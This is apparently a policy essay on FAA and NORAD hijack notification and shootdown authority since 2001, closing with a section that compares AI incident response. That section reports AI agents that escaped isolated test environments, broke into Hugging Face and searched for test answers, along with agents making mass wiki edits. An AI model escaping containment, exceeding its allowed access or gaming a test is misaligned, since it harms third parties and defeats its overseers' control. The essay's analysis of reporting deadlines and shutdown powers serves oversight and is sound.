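| American 11 | No answer from 8:13:47 | 8:19 | 8:37:52 | About 19 min |
| United 175 | Changed code, noticed at 8:51 | 8:51 | 9:03 | About 12 min |
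| American 77 | No radio or transponder from 8:56 | 9:01 | 9:34 | About 33 min |
| United 93 | Sounds of a struggle at 9:28 | 9:28 | 10:07 | About 39 min |

The extra time would still not have saved the North Tower. If the Otis crews had taken as long to launch as they did that day and flown at the speed NORAD assumed, they would have reached New York at about 8:51, four minutes after American 11 hit the tower but 12 minutes before United 175 hit the South Tower.

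On an open line, Indianapolis Center would also have heard Boston Center's reports about American 11, and when American 77 went silent, it would have been less likely to assume that the plane had crashed.

Most planes that stop answering have a radio problem or a pilot on the wrong frequency, so under the five-minute rule listeners have to pick out the dangerous case from many harmless ones. This is still better than the situation in 2001, when each center decided for itself whether to tell anyone outside the FAA about a silent plane.

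### Radar, patrols and a plan for clearing the sky

Better notification helps little if NORAD cannot see or reach the plane. In 2001, its sectors relied mainly on radars near the country's borders and coasts. The government has since connected the sectors to FAA radars in the interior.

The fighters fly under Operation Noble Eagle, the air defense mission that began on September 11. For months NORAD kept armed jets circling over Washington and New York around the clock. In 2002 it switched to irregular patrols, backed by crews on alert on the ground. In a 2009 review, the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) counted 18 alert sites, up from seven on the day of the attacks. It also found that the Air Force had not set up the alert force as a permanent mission, although its own directives required it to. Because the force had been cut in the 1990s, it was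 reasonable to worry that it might shrink again.

For the capital, the government added a coordination center in Herndon, where representatives of the FAA, the military, the Secret Service, the Capitol Police and other agencies work in the same room. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress that pilots had violated restricted airspace around the country about 3,400 times between the attacks and the end of 2004. Private and other general aviation pilots accounted for 88 percent of the violations. The GAO also found that no single agency was in charge of responding to them.

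Sliney, in Herndon, improvised the order to land every aircraft, but written rules now cover such an order. The *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the commander of NORAD, or of one of its regions or sectors, restrict or stop air traffic in an emergency. The commander must first consult the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration, and must try to get the secretary of defense's approval if there is time. Every FAA center must keep a plan for quickly landing or diverting all its aircraft and review it each year, and the agencies must test the system at least annually.

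NORAD is to announce any such restrictions on both the Domestic Events Network and its own "Noble Eagle Conferences". Using both should reach more people, but the response to an attack could again run on more than one call, as it did in 2001, and somebody would have to keep the two consistent.

### Today's procedure beside the 2001 chain

The full hijacking procedure is no longer public. The FAA's *Section 2. Emergency Assistance* calls a hijacking "a matter of national security" and refers controllers to Order 7610.4, the successor to the document that contained the civil rules in 2001. The 2023 version of the order, *Sensitive Procedures and Requirements for Special Operations* (2023), was available only on the FAA's internal network. The FAA replaced that version in August 2025.

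In October 2023 the FAA moved part of the paragraph on hijack escorts into an unrestricted order, where it remained public until the agency deleted it in August 2025. *Non-Sensitive Procedures and Requirements for Special Operations* (2025) explains that the FAA had moved the text inadvertently and that the restricted order still contained all of it. The FAA's *Section 5. Forwarding Information* preserves the deleted passage, which describes what happens once the military has chosen a unit for the escort.

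With that passage and the current reporting rules, most of the chain can be compared with the one in force on September 11.

| Link | 2001 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a report | The pilot confirms a hijacking | Any of a dozen listed signs |
| Who hears inside the FAA | Supervisor, center managers, regional office, headquarters, hijack coordinator | Supervisor, then the coordinators on the network |
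| How NORAD hears | From the Pentagon, after the secretary of defense approves an escort | From the network, at the same time as the FAA's coordinators |
| Who approves an escort | The secretary of defense | Not public |
| Who names the military unit to the center | The Pentagon, through the hijack coordinator | The network's coordinator, on the open line |
| Who gives the military the plane's position | The center | The center, which also files the fighters' flight plan |

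The written procedure in 2001 required eleven handoffs before NEADS received an order. A report now reaches NORAD's sectors after two, from controller to supervisor and from supervisor to the network. The counts are not quite comparable because the old chain ended in a launch order and the new one ends in a warning. But NEADS lacked even a warning for three of the four flights, and Marr and Arnold's response to American 11 showed that NORAD could launch quickly once warned.

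The last link in the table may also matter, because a standard flight plan sent the Langley fighters out over the Atlantic. Under the newer passage, the FAA center handling the hijacked plane must work out an intercept route with the military and file it.

Controllers still assign transponder code 7500 when a pilot reports a hijacking, and must assume the worst if the pilot says nothing more. In 2006, Zinser found that four of the five procedures from before the attacks remained in force alongside the new one, and he recommended that the FAA remove any that were inconsistent or duplicative.

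Until October 2025, 24 years after the attacks, the FAA's instructions for stray balloons still involved the Pentagon's command center, a remnant of the old notification system. *Reporting Suspicious Balloon Activities; Reporting Derelict Balloons/Objects* (2025) replaced the command center with the air defense sector. The emergency traffic plan is also out of date. In July 2026 it still divided the continental United States among three NORAD sectors, although NORAD had merged the northeastern and southeastern ones years earlier. Neither lapse is likely to have delayed a response to a hijacking, but people do consult written rules in an emergency, and on September 11 Boston Center called an alert site that the military had closed.

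### Two evacuations of the Capitol

The network's first well-known failure came on June 9, 2004, when police evacuated the Capitol as a plane carrying the governor of Kentucky approached Washington for President Ronald Reagan's funeral. The plane's transponder was not working. A House subcommittee report, summarized by Zinser, found that the FAA made three errors. It let the plane into the restricted zone around the capital without a working transponder. It then announced on the network that the transponder was sending a signal and that only the altitude reading was missing. Finally, its staff failed to recognize an unidentified radar echo as the governor's plane.

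The second error probably made the third more likely, because anyone who believed the announcement would have been looking for a plane with a transponder signal. Identifying a radar echo without a transponder signal was an old problem, which both the FAA and NEADS had failed to solve in the search for American 11. The open line added a new problem, because it can spread a wrong description to every agency at once. The FAA responded by requiring every aircraft in the zone to have a working transponder that reported altitude, and by retraining all its controllers to use the network. Two years later, it told Zinser that its errors had caused no similar incidents.

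The next mistaken evacuation involving an FAA failure came on April 20, 2022, when the Capitol Police ordered people out because of an aircraft they considered a probable threat. It was an Army plane carrying the Golden Knights, a parachute team that was jumping into a baseball stadium just over a mile away. The FAA knew about the display but had not told the Capitol Police, and it later apologized.

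As in 2001, one agency did not pass on information that another needed, although this time the result was a false alarm. The duty to report suspicious aircraft could not have prevented it, because the people who had arranged the flight saw nothing suspicious about it. Somebody had to realize that the flight would look alarming to officers who did not know about it, and a list of warning signs for controllers does not help with that.

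### A hotline that nobody missed

In May 2025 Franklin McIntosh, a senior FAA air traffic official, told the Senate Commerce Committee that a separate hotline, between controllers at the Pentagon and at Washington's Reagan National Airport, had not worked since March 2022. The FAA found out only after May 1, 2025, when two airliners broke off their landings because an Army helicopter was flying near the Pentagon.

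The controllers could still call each other on ordinary telephones, so the broken hotline only slowed communication. It was a maintenance failure, which played no known part on September 11. But it somewhat resembled Belger's belief that morning that the Pentagon was listening to the FAA's call, because in both cases people relied on a connection they had not checked. A hotline used only in emergencies is especially easy to neglect, and a short daily test call would have revealed the fault.

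### Lasers near El Paso

In 2026 the FAA and the Pentagon clashed over a weapon. Late on February 10 the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, but lifted it within hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Says Cartel Drone Prompted Brief El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's explanation that the FAA and the Defense Department had "acted swiftly" against a Mexican cartel's drone.

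Anonymous officials gave a different account. The Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use a military laser against drones earlier that week, according to *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026). DW reported that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risks to air traffic on February 20, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval. The target may not have been a drone. One source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) said it was a balloon.

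The anonymous account is more convincing because an unresolved argument about a laser, unlike a single drone, explains why the FAA announced a ten-day closure. *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (Lee and Boak, 2026) is also one of several news reports that give much the same account, each from its own sources.

If this account is right, the step that failed was approval before use. FAA rules require agencies with counter-drone weapons to work with the FAA to assess the risks to other aircraft. But the FAA could not make the Army wait, so it used its own authority to close the airspace. Sliney did something similar on September 11 when he stopped takeoffs while executives were still talking.

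Unlike in 2001, when the military needed information that the FAA had, at El Paso the FAA needed the military to hold off until the two had agreed. Secrecy was again part of the background, because the FAA treats other agencies' counter-drone operations as sensitive or classified. Its staff may discuss them with the network's coordinators only by landline, and classified information is not allowed on the network itself. Controllers may therefore be unable to use the network to share some of the facts they most need about these weapons.

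A second incident followed within weeks. The military used a laser to bring down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection, according to lawmakers (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). The FAA closed more airspace. Similar misidentifications occurred on September 11, when NEADS more than once sent fighters to check on what turned out to be American jets, though nobody fired.

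The agencies have since tried to settle their differences. In March the FAA and the Pentagon agreed to test the laser in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). On November 9 the departments of Transportation, War (the renamed Defense Department), Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on how to evaluate and deploy counter-drone systems. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports that a safety assessment of the laser was complete. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, links the agreement to a recent surge in drone flights over sensitive sites.

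A joint process for approving weapons should make a dispute like the first less likely. It would do less to prevent one like the second, because the crew operating the laser needed to know within minutes whose drone they were looking at.

### When the FAA's own lines fail

Four days after that agreement, the FAA stopped departures across the country because of "communication issues impacting multiple Air Route Traffic Control Centers". It had halted traffic nationwide only twice before, on September 11, 2001, and in January 2023, according to *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026). *Trump administration blames ‘overloaded’ systems for ground stop* (Funk and Weissert, 2026) reported that the administration blamed overloaded systems and that flights resumed that night. *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* (Ma, 2026)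 reported that the White House Situation Room became involved, but that officials concluded a cyberattack was not the cause.

The FAA's statement that afternoon did not mention the Domestic Events Network, which connects these same centers. If the network shares equipment with the lines that failed, a single fault could prevent several centers at once from reporting a hijacking. That would be a new weakness, because on September 11 the centers' telephones worked and Boston Center bypassed FAA headquarters by calling NEADS directly.

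## Giving the authority to shoot in advance

Better communication gives NORAD more warning, but somebody still has to decide whether to shoot. On September 11, the president or the secretary of defense was supposed to make that decision, and it reached NEADS after the last plane had crashed. Within days, the government gave two generals advance authority to make the decision.

### Two generals and a last resort

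Schmitt (2001), in *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets*, reported that Bush had authorized two officers to order an airliner shot down without asking him. Arnold had the authority for the continental United States and Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz for Alaska. Eberhart said in an interview that the two officers could use it only when an attack was seconds away and there was no time to consult him or the president. "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the president," he said.

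At a Pentagon briefing on September 27, which appears in CNN's *America's New War* (2001), Rumsfeld said that if time allowed, the decision to shoot would go up to the combatant commander, then to himself, then to Bush. He wanted to keep the authority with senior officers. He said rules of engagement usually give service members some freedom because they may have to defend themselves. A hijacked airliner endangers its passengers and people on the ground, but not the fighter pilot behind it, so he said the authority did not have to go "down very far". A reporter asked whether a pilot who saw an airliner heading for the White House and could not reach anyone was allowed to shoot. Rumsfeld would not answer, and later said that precise rules would help attackers get around them.

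The delegation may have been less new than it seemed. A declassified staff paper, the 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, found that NORAD's rules before the attacks let its commander declare a force "hostile" and order an engagement in peacetime. The definition of a hostile force included civilians who showed hostile intent. The staff thought the rules had been written for attacks from abroad, but found nothing in them that excluded attacks from inside the country.

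This fits poorly with what Bush and Cheney told the Commission, that nobody in the Defense Department had the authority before September 11. The memo was preliminary, and Eberhart does not seem to have read the rules that way. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Kevin's NORAD HQ notes* (2004), he recalled exercises in which officers took the question of shooting down an airliner to the president or the secretary, always with plenty of time. If the memo is right, he may have had a power on September 11 that nobody was prepared to use. Naming the generals at least removed the doubt about whether they had the authority.

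Steven Armstrong, NORAD's chief of air defense operations, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Noble Eagle Flies On* (2013) that trained "engagement authorities" at regional air defense centers make the decision to shoot, which no longer rests with the highest levels of government. He said fighter pilots report what they see to these authorities, but may fire only on orders or in self-defense. That gives pilots much less discretion than the "weapons free" order Wherley gave at Andrews on September 11.

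Presidents can still make the decision under the arrangement Armstrong describes. In February 2023, Joe Biden authorized NORAD fighters to shoot down a high-altitude object over Canada after speaking to the Canadian prime minister, according to the Pentagon's *Statement on Today's Actions by North American Aerospace Defense Command*. In that case, there was time to ask him. NORAD does not publish the exact conditions under which an engagement authority may act alone.

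### A lost Cessna over Washington

On May 11, 2005, the pilots of a Cessna 150, a small single-engine plane, got lost and flew toward the White House. The plane spent 46 minutes inside Washington's outer defense zone before its closest approach, according to AVweb's *Incursion Flight Is Dissected*. For 11 of those minutes, customs aircraft and fighters tried to intercept it and work out whether the pilots were confused or hostile, according to HeraldNet's *Rumsfeld OK’d shooting errant plane, officials say* (2005).

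Lieutenant Colonel Tim Lehman made three passes in his F-16, dropping flares to make the Cessna turn west. The White House raised its alert level from yellow to orange to red. The Cessna finally turned away within three miles of the building, about two minutes' flight at its speed of 90 knots. The fighters made it land, and nobody fired at it.

Officials disagreed about whether Rumsfeld had authorized the military to shoot. Two unnamed federal officials told the Washington Post that he had authorized it if necessary, and one said the plane had come within "15 to 20 seconds" of destruction. Rumsfeld called the report of his authorization "totally not true", according to Dawn. According to AVweb's *Incursion Pilot Loses Certificate*, a Pentagon spokesperson said nobody had asked Rumsfeld and the situation had not required his involvement. At a briefing the day after the incident, the White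 House (2005) said the procedures had not required the president's authority either.

Rumsfeld's denial deserves more weight than the anonymous claim because he made it publicly, though he had reason to play down how close the military had come to shooting. Lehman was prepared to fire, but on either account he knew the decision was not his. He said it came from "outside of my cockpit", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot involved in DC intercept confident in security network*.

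The military never judged the Cessna hostile, so holding fire was reasonable even before anyone knew that the pilots were lost. But the plane's low speed gave officials time to wait. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2005) estimated that a faster twin-engine plane full of explosives could cross the no-fly zone and hit the White House in eight minutes. That estimate seems too long, because the zone reached about 25 kilometers from the White House and a plane flying twice as fast as the Cessna would have covered that in four and a half minutes.

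Two flights in April 2009 show why intercepting a plane may not reveal what its pilot wants. Missouri state troopers arrested Adam Leon after a long, slow chase and reported that he had been trying to kill himself. An FAA official who monitored the flight said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Don't Cross That Line* that Leon "would have gotten his wish" if he had turned toward Chicago. Eighteen days later, William Wales, a retiree flying to visit his daughter, strayed over Washington and did not answer calls from F-16 pilots. Air defense staff alerted NORAD and braced for an order to fire.

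### Speed and error

The strongest argument for delegation is that it saves time. On September 11, Cheney's first order took up to 21 minutes to reach NEADS. Under the new rules, Arnold could have given the order himself as soon as he knew about United 93. NEADS learned of that hijacking at 10:07, and the 9/11 Commission estimated that the plane would have reached Washington no earlier than 10:13 and probably before 10:23. Arnold would have had only minutes, and the fighters would still have had to find the plane. Delegation would have made little difference for the other three planes, because NEADS had no target.

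Delegation also makes it clearer who decides and what the order means. On September 11, even NORAD's commander and its pilots understood their rules differently. When the military raised its alert level to DEFCON 3 at 10:46, different rules of engagement took effect. Eberhart told the Commission's staff that this changed nothing for the pilots, but the Langley pilots had told the staff it was a "big deal". An officer who regularly practises the decision can learn the conditions in advance and discuss them with the people who will carry it out.

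On September 11, Bush was frustrated that nobody could find Rumsfeld. Sixteen days later, Rumsfeld told reporters that delegating the authority to shoot would rarely matter, because he, the president and the combatant commanders were "never more than a minute or two away from a secure phone".

The main argument against delegation is that it makes mistakes easier. Consulting superiors takes time, but one of them may know something the general does not. According to American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*, Eberhart testified in 2004 that NORAD could now shoot down all four planes in a similar attack, but that shooting down a hijacked plane would often be a terrible error. The hijackers might not intend to use it as a weapon. At the 2001 briefing, a reporter asked how passengers who were fighting hijackers could be sure that the military would not shoot them down. Rumsfeld replied that pilots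 had not shot at any planes and that the rules were under continuous review, which did not answer the question.

Delegation also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Bush approved the rules, so he was accountable for them, but voters cannot remove a general who applies them badly. Secrecy makes this worse. After the Cessna incident, the public could not tell whether the secretary of defense had been involved, let alone which officer could have ordered the plane shot down.

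The generals worried more that pilots would hesitate than that they would shoot too soon. General Hugh Shelton, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2001 that pilots might take too long because they wanted to be very sure. Eberhart feared that they would be "trigger hesitant", according to CBS News' *Preparing For The Unthinkable*. By 2003 crews were practising the procedures as often as four times a week, commanders had to authenticate shootdown orders, and the people involved went through repeated psychological screening.

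By 2013 the District of Columbia's Air National Guard had scrambled more than 4,000 times, and Armstrong said there had been no real suicide attack from the air since 2001. This record is good evidence of the officers' restraint, but it doesn't show whether they would give the order in time if they had to.

### Korean Air 85: strong evidence that was wrong

Korean Air Flight 85, a Boeing 747 bound for New York with 215 passengers, came closer to disaster on September 11 than Delta 1989 did, because officials had apparently good evidence that hijackers had taken it. At 11:08 a.m. Eastern time, its pilots sent their airline a text message containing "HJK", a code for a hijacking. They had been discussing the day's events with the airline, according to *Korean Air Flight 085*. The plane later transmitted a hijack code on its transponder as well, which Davidson (2011) still found mysterious almost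 ten years after the attacks.

US officials and Jean Chrétien, Canada's prime minister, authorized fighters to shoot the plane down if it did not cooperate. The pilots obeyed an order to divert to Whitehorse, in the Yukon, and landed there at 2:54 p.m., escorted by F-15s. Alaskan officials had already reported that the scare was false, but the police treated the plane as hijacked, according to the Whitehorse Daily Star's *Aircraft hijacking initially feared* (2001). Alaska Native News reported that officials established that nobody had hijacked the plane only after taking the co-pilot off and questioning him.

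The text message and the transponder code both came from the same crew, so the code added less evidence of a hijacking than an officer might reasonably have thought. The pilots' obedience was better evidence of whether the plane was a threat, since suicide hijackers would have had little reason to land in Whitehorse. Even that test could have failed if the plane's radio had broken down.

The case also weakens the argument that the risk of error comes from delegation. A prime minister was involved, and nearly four hours passed between the message and the landing, yet senior officials still authorized fighters to shoot down a plane that had not been hijacked. The passengers were protected because the pilots could fire only if the plane refused to cooperate.

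### How sure an officer would have to be

If the only aim were to save as many lives as possible, a calculation can show how certain someone would need to be of a hijacking before deciding to shoot. Let *p* be the probability that hijackers control the plane and will crash it into a target. Let *A* be the number of people aboard and *G* the number of deaths on the ground that shooting would prevent. Assume that if the plane is hijacked, everyone aboard will die whether or not it is shot down.

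If the pilot shoots, *A* people die. If he does not, nobody dies when the suspicion is false, and *A* + *G* people die when it is true. The expected number of deaths from holding fire is therefore *p* × (*A* + *G*). Shooting saves lives on average only when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *G*)

If 78 people are aboard and the crash would kill 125 on the ground, as many as died in the Pentagon, the threshold is 78/203, or about 0.38. The table shows how the threshold changes with these numbers.

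| People aboard | Deaths prevented on the ground | Shooting saves lives on average if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 125 | 0.38 |
| 215 (Korean Air 85's passengers) | 125 | 0.63 |
| 78 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 2 (a small plane) | 20 | 0.09 |

By this reasoning, an officer in the first case who thought there was a 40 percent chance of an attack should order the pilot to fire, even though the plane would more likely be harmless. For a small plane approaching a crowded building, the officer should give the order even at 10 percent.

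In practice, nobody could estimate *p* that precisely within a few minutes. More than 4,000 scrambles without an attack suggest that *p* starts out extremely low for any plane that fighters are sent to inspect. The officer would therefore need strong evidence to reach any of these thresholds, and Korean Air 85 shows that seemingly strong evidence can be wrong.

The formula also leaves out several things that would raise the threshold. Wreckage could kill people on the ground, and 20 such deaths in the first example would raise the threshold from 0.38 to 0.48. Passengers might also retake the plane, or the hijackers might decide to land. A one-in-four chance that everyone would survive a real hijacking would raise the threshold from 0.38 to 0.51.

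The formula compares shooting now with never shooting, so it leaves out any value waiting may have. Lehman's three passes gave the Cessna's pilots more chances to turn. There may also be other ways to stop a plane. At a hearing in 2004, a different Lehman, 9/11 Commission member John Lehman, said that Israel's air force carried missiles with inert warheads, designed to force airliners down without destroying them. Myers said he knew of at least one classified American program to provide that option.

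Finally, the formula treats a death the government causes as equal to one it fails to prevent. Germany's highest court rejected that assumption.

### The German court's answer

Germany's Aviation Security Act of January 2005 let the defence minister order a plane shot down if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent the attack. Lawmakers were responding to September 11 and to an incident in January 2003, when an armed man seized a light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice president of the German parliament, was one of six people who challenged the law.

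The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the power to shoot. The court held that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in this kind of emergency. It also held that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and human dignity, because the state would be killing them to save others and treating them as "mere objects", as the hijackers already had.

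The court answered the main arguments for the law in turn.

| Argument for shooting | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| People who board a plane accept the risk | This is an "entirely preposterous fiction" |
| The passengers will die anyway | Their dignity does not depend on how long they have left, and nobody can be sure they will die |
| The passengers have become part of the weapon | This treats people as things |
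| Citizens may have to sacrifice themselves for the state | The law dealt with attacks that did not threaten the state's existence |
| The state must protect people on the ground | It may use only constitutional means, and it must protect the passengers too |

Under this reasoning, no value of *p* would make shooting lawful with innocent people aboard. The judges still took uncertainty seriously. A pilots' association told them that fighters can get only so close to a suspicious plane and that officials would usually be guessing at the hijackers' aims until the end. It warned that they might therefore give the order too early.

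The court held that shooting down an unmanned plane, or one carrying only attackers, would not violate human dignity. It reasoned that attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away or landing. But it declared the whole provision void because the federal government had lacked the power to enact it.

Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, agreed that the government lacked this power, but argued that the court could have stopped there. He thought it had bowed to public expectations by going further. Parliament can amend the constitution to give the government new powers, but no amendment may affect human dignity. By ruling on dignity, the judges therefore prevented parliament from authorizing the killing of innocent passengers. Lepsius also noted that the constitution allows some limits on the right to life but none on dignity, so a court should not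 invoke dignity lightly.

Supporters of the law had a more basic objection, which was that people on the ground are innocent too and may die because the state holds back. The court's answer depends on a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. Many people accept that difference, but it is harder to defend as the number of people at risk on the ground grows. Hijackers may also learn from a public ban that a plane full of passengers is safe from German fighters, which is the kind of advantage Rumsfeld wanted to deny them. An official who gave the order anyway would be acting without legal authority, and the judges did not decide whether that official could be punished under criminal law.

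Later rulings dealt with who could deploy the armed forces. In July 2012 both panels of the Federal Constitutional Court (2012), sitting together, allowed military weapons in catastrophic emergencies, but only as a last resort. The court also held that when an emergency affects more than one German state, the whole cabinet must decide, however urgent the case. Neither the cabinet itself nor an ordinary law can delegate that decision to one minister. Justice Reinhard Gaier agreed about the cabinet but dissented on weapons. He argued that the court had in effect amended the constitution after the government had failed to win enough votes to do so.

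The Federal Constitutional Court applied this ruling in March 2013 (*Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013). It struck down the defence minister's power to decide alone in urgent cases that crossed state borders, but upheld the rules allowing fighters to divert a plane, force it to land, threaten it or fire warning shots.

The German position on delegation is therefore almost the opposite of the American one, and it makes the decision slower. The judges had acknowledged in 2006 that the cabinet generally could not decide quickly enough to authorize a shootdown. In Frankfurt, officials took about half an hour to realize that the hijacker was a confused man acting alone, which might have been long enough to consult a cabinet by telephone. On September 11, controllers at Dulles noticed American 77 less than six minutes before it hit the Pentagon.

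## What the case shows about AI incidents that outrun agencies

AI systems can act faster than hijackers, but the best-documented AI incident so far went on for days before anyone traced it to its source. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and searched for the answers to the test.

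The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is safe |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
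| July 20 | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to find out that its own agents were responsible, about 120 times as long as the whole September 11 attack. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by itself, KQED reported. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not yet know which model was behind it.

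The public waited longer to hear about another case. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that, beginning in May, OpenAI agents working on web research tasks made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki. According to Mission Local, Reuters revealed OpenAI's connection months later.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster on July 28. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models, stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. That hour began at detection, so it excludes the time the activity went unnoticed.

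### Deadlines that start with discovery

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

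Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a general 24-hour reporting limit, modeled on rules in other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on the event's severity. Airlines must report an accident immediately, and laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours.

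| Interval | Length | Multiple of the September 11 attack |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attack | 109 minutes | 1 |
| Ortega's proposed notice | 24 hours | 13 |
| New York | 72 hours | 40 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 66 |
| July 2026, from break-in to source | 9 days | 119 |
| California, ordinary case | 15 days | 198 |

Even the shortest of these deadlines would be too long to help in an attack as fast as September 11. They would not have helped much in July 2026 either, because they start when a company discovers an incident, and most of the delay came before discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 19, a 24-hour rule would have required a report on July 20, one day before the company disclosed it publicly.

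Starting the reporting deadline earlier would have made a bigger difference. OpenAI had an alert about the agents' activity on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. A report within 24 hours of that alert would have given officials 13 days' warning. Under California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due on July 12, the second day of the break-in.

But California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it was unclear whether the hack qualified. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as injuries or deaths. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.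 New York and Illinois use the same definition. A company may be unable to tell whether an event meets it until somebody has investigated, yet the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Ortega's definition is better on this point. Before releasing a model, a company would have to write its case that the model does not threaten national security. It would then report any event that weakened a claim in that case, whether or not anyone was harmed. However, the proposal covers only models that are already public, so as written it would not have covered the main model in the July incident, a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

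### Who in the government could act

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The FBI can investigate a break-in, and Hugging Face reported this one to law enforcement, but an investigation doesn't shut anything down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the response to major cyber incidents but depends heavily on what companies choose to report. California receives its incident reports confidentially, through the office described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state can forward them to the federal government, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, so a warning could have to pass through a state office before it reached Washington.

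The White House has more influence over which models companies release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Trump administration's current approach amounts to approval before release. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

In early December, Congress was considering three major bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced with Jay Obernolte, required independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced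 in House*. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A power to block releases would not have helped with a prototype inside OpenAI. Resident evaluators might have noticed the trouble in May or June if the company had shown them what its own staff were seeing.

A fourth bill deals more directly with who can stop a system that is already running. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The bill's existence suggests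 that no official clearly has this power now. None of these bills is law, and Congress has been slow with others. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### What the exercises tested

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour AI emergency exercise that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, ran four times as part of its "Day After AGI" series. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) The 50 participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts.

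The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants did not know who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they favored a forceful response, including steps to preempt Chinese action near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could not easily do both, so they considered it very important to find the source quickly. They also looked for steps that would help in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

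In every run, the participants wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to reach the companies that ran them, or what else a shutdown would break. They thought the country needed a detailed plan before such a crisis began.

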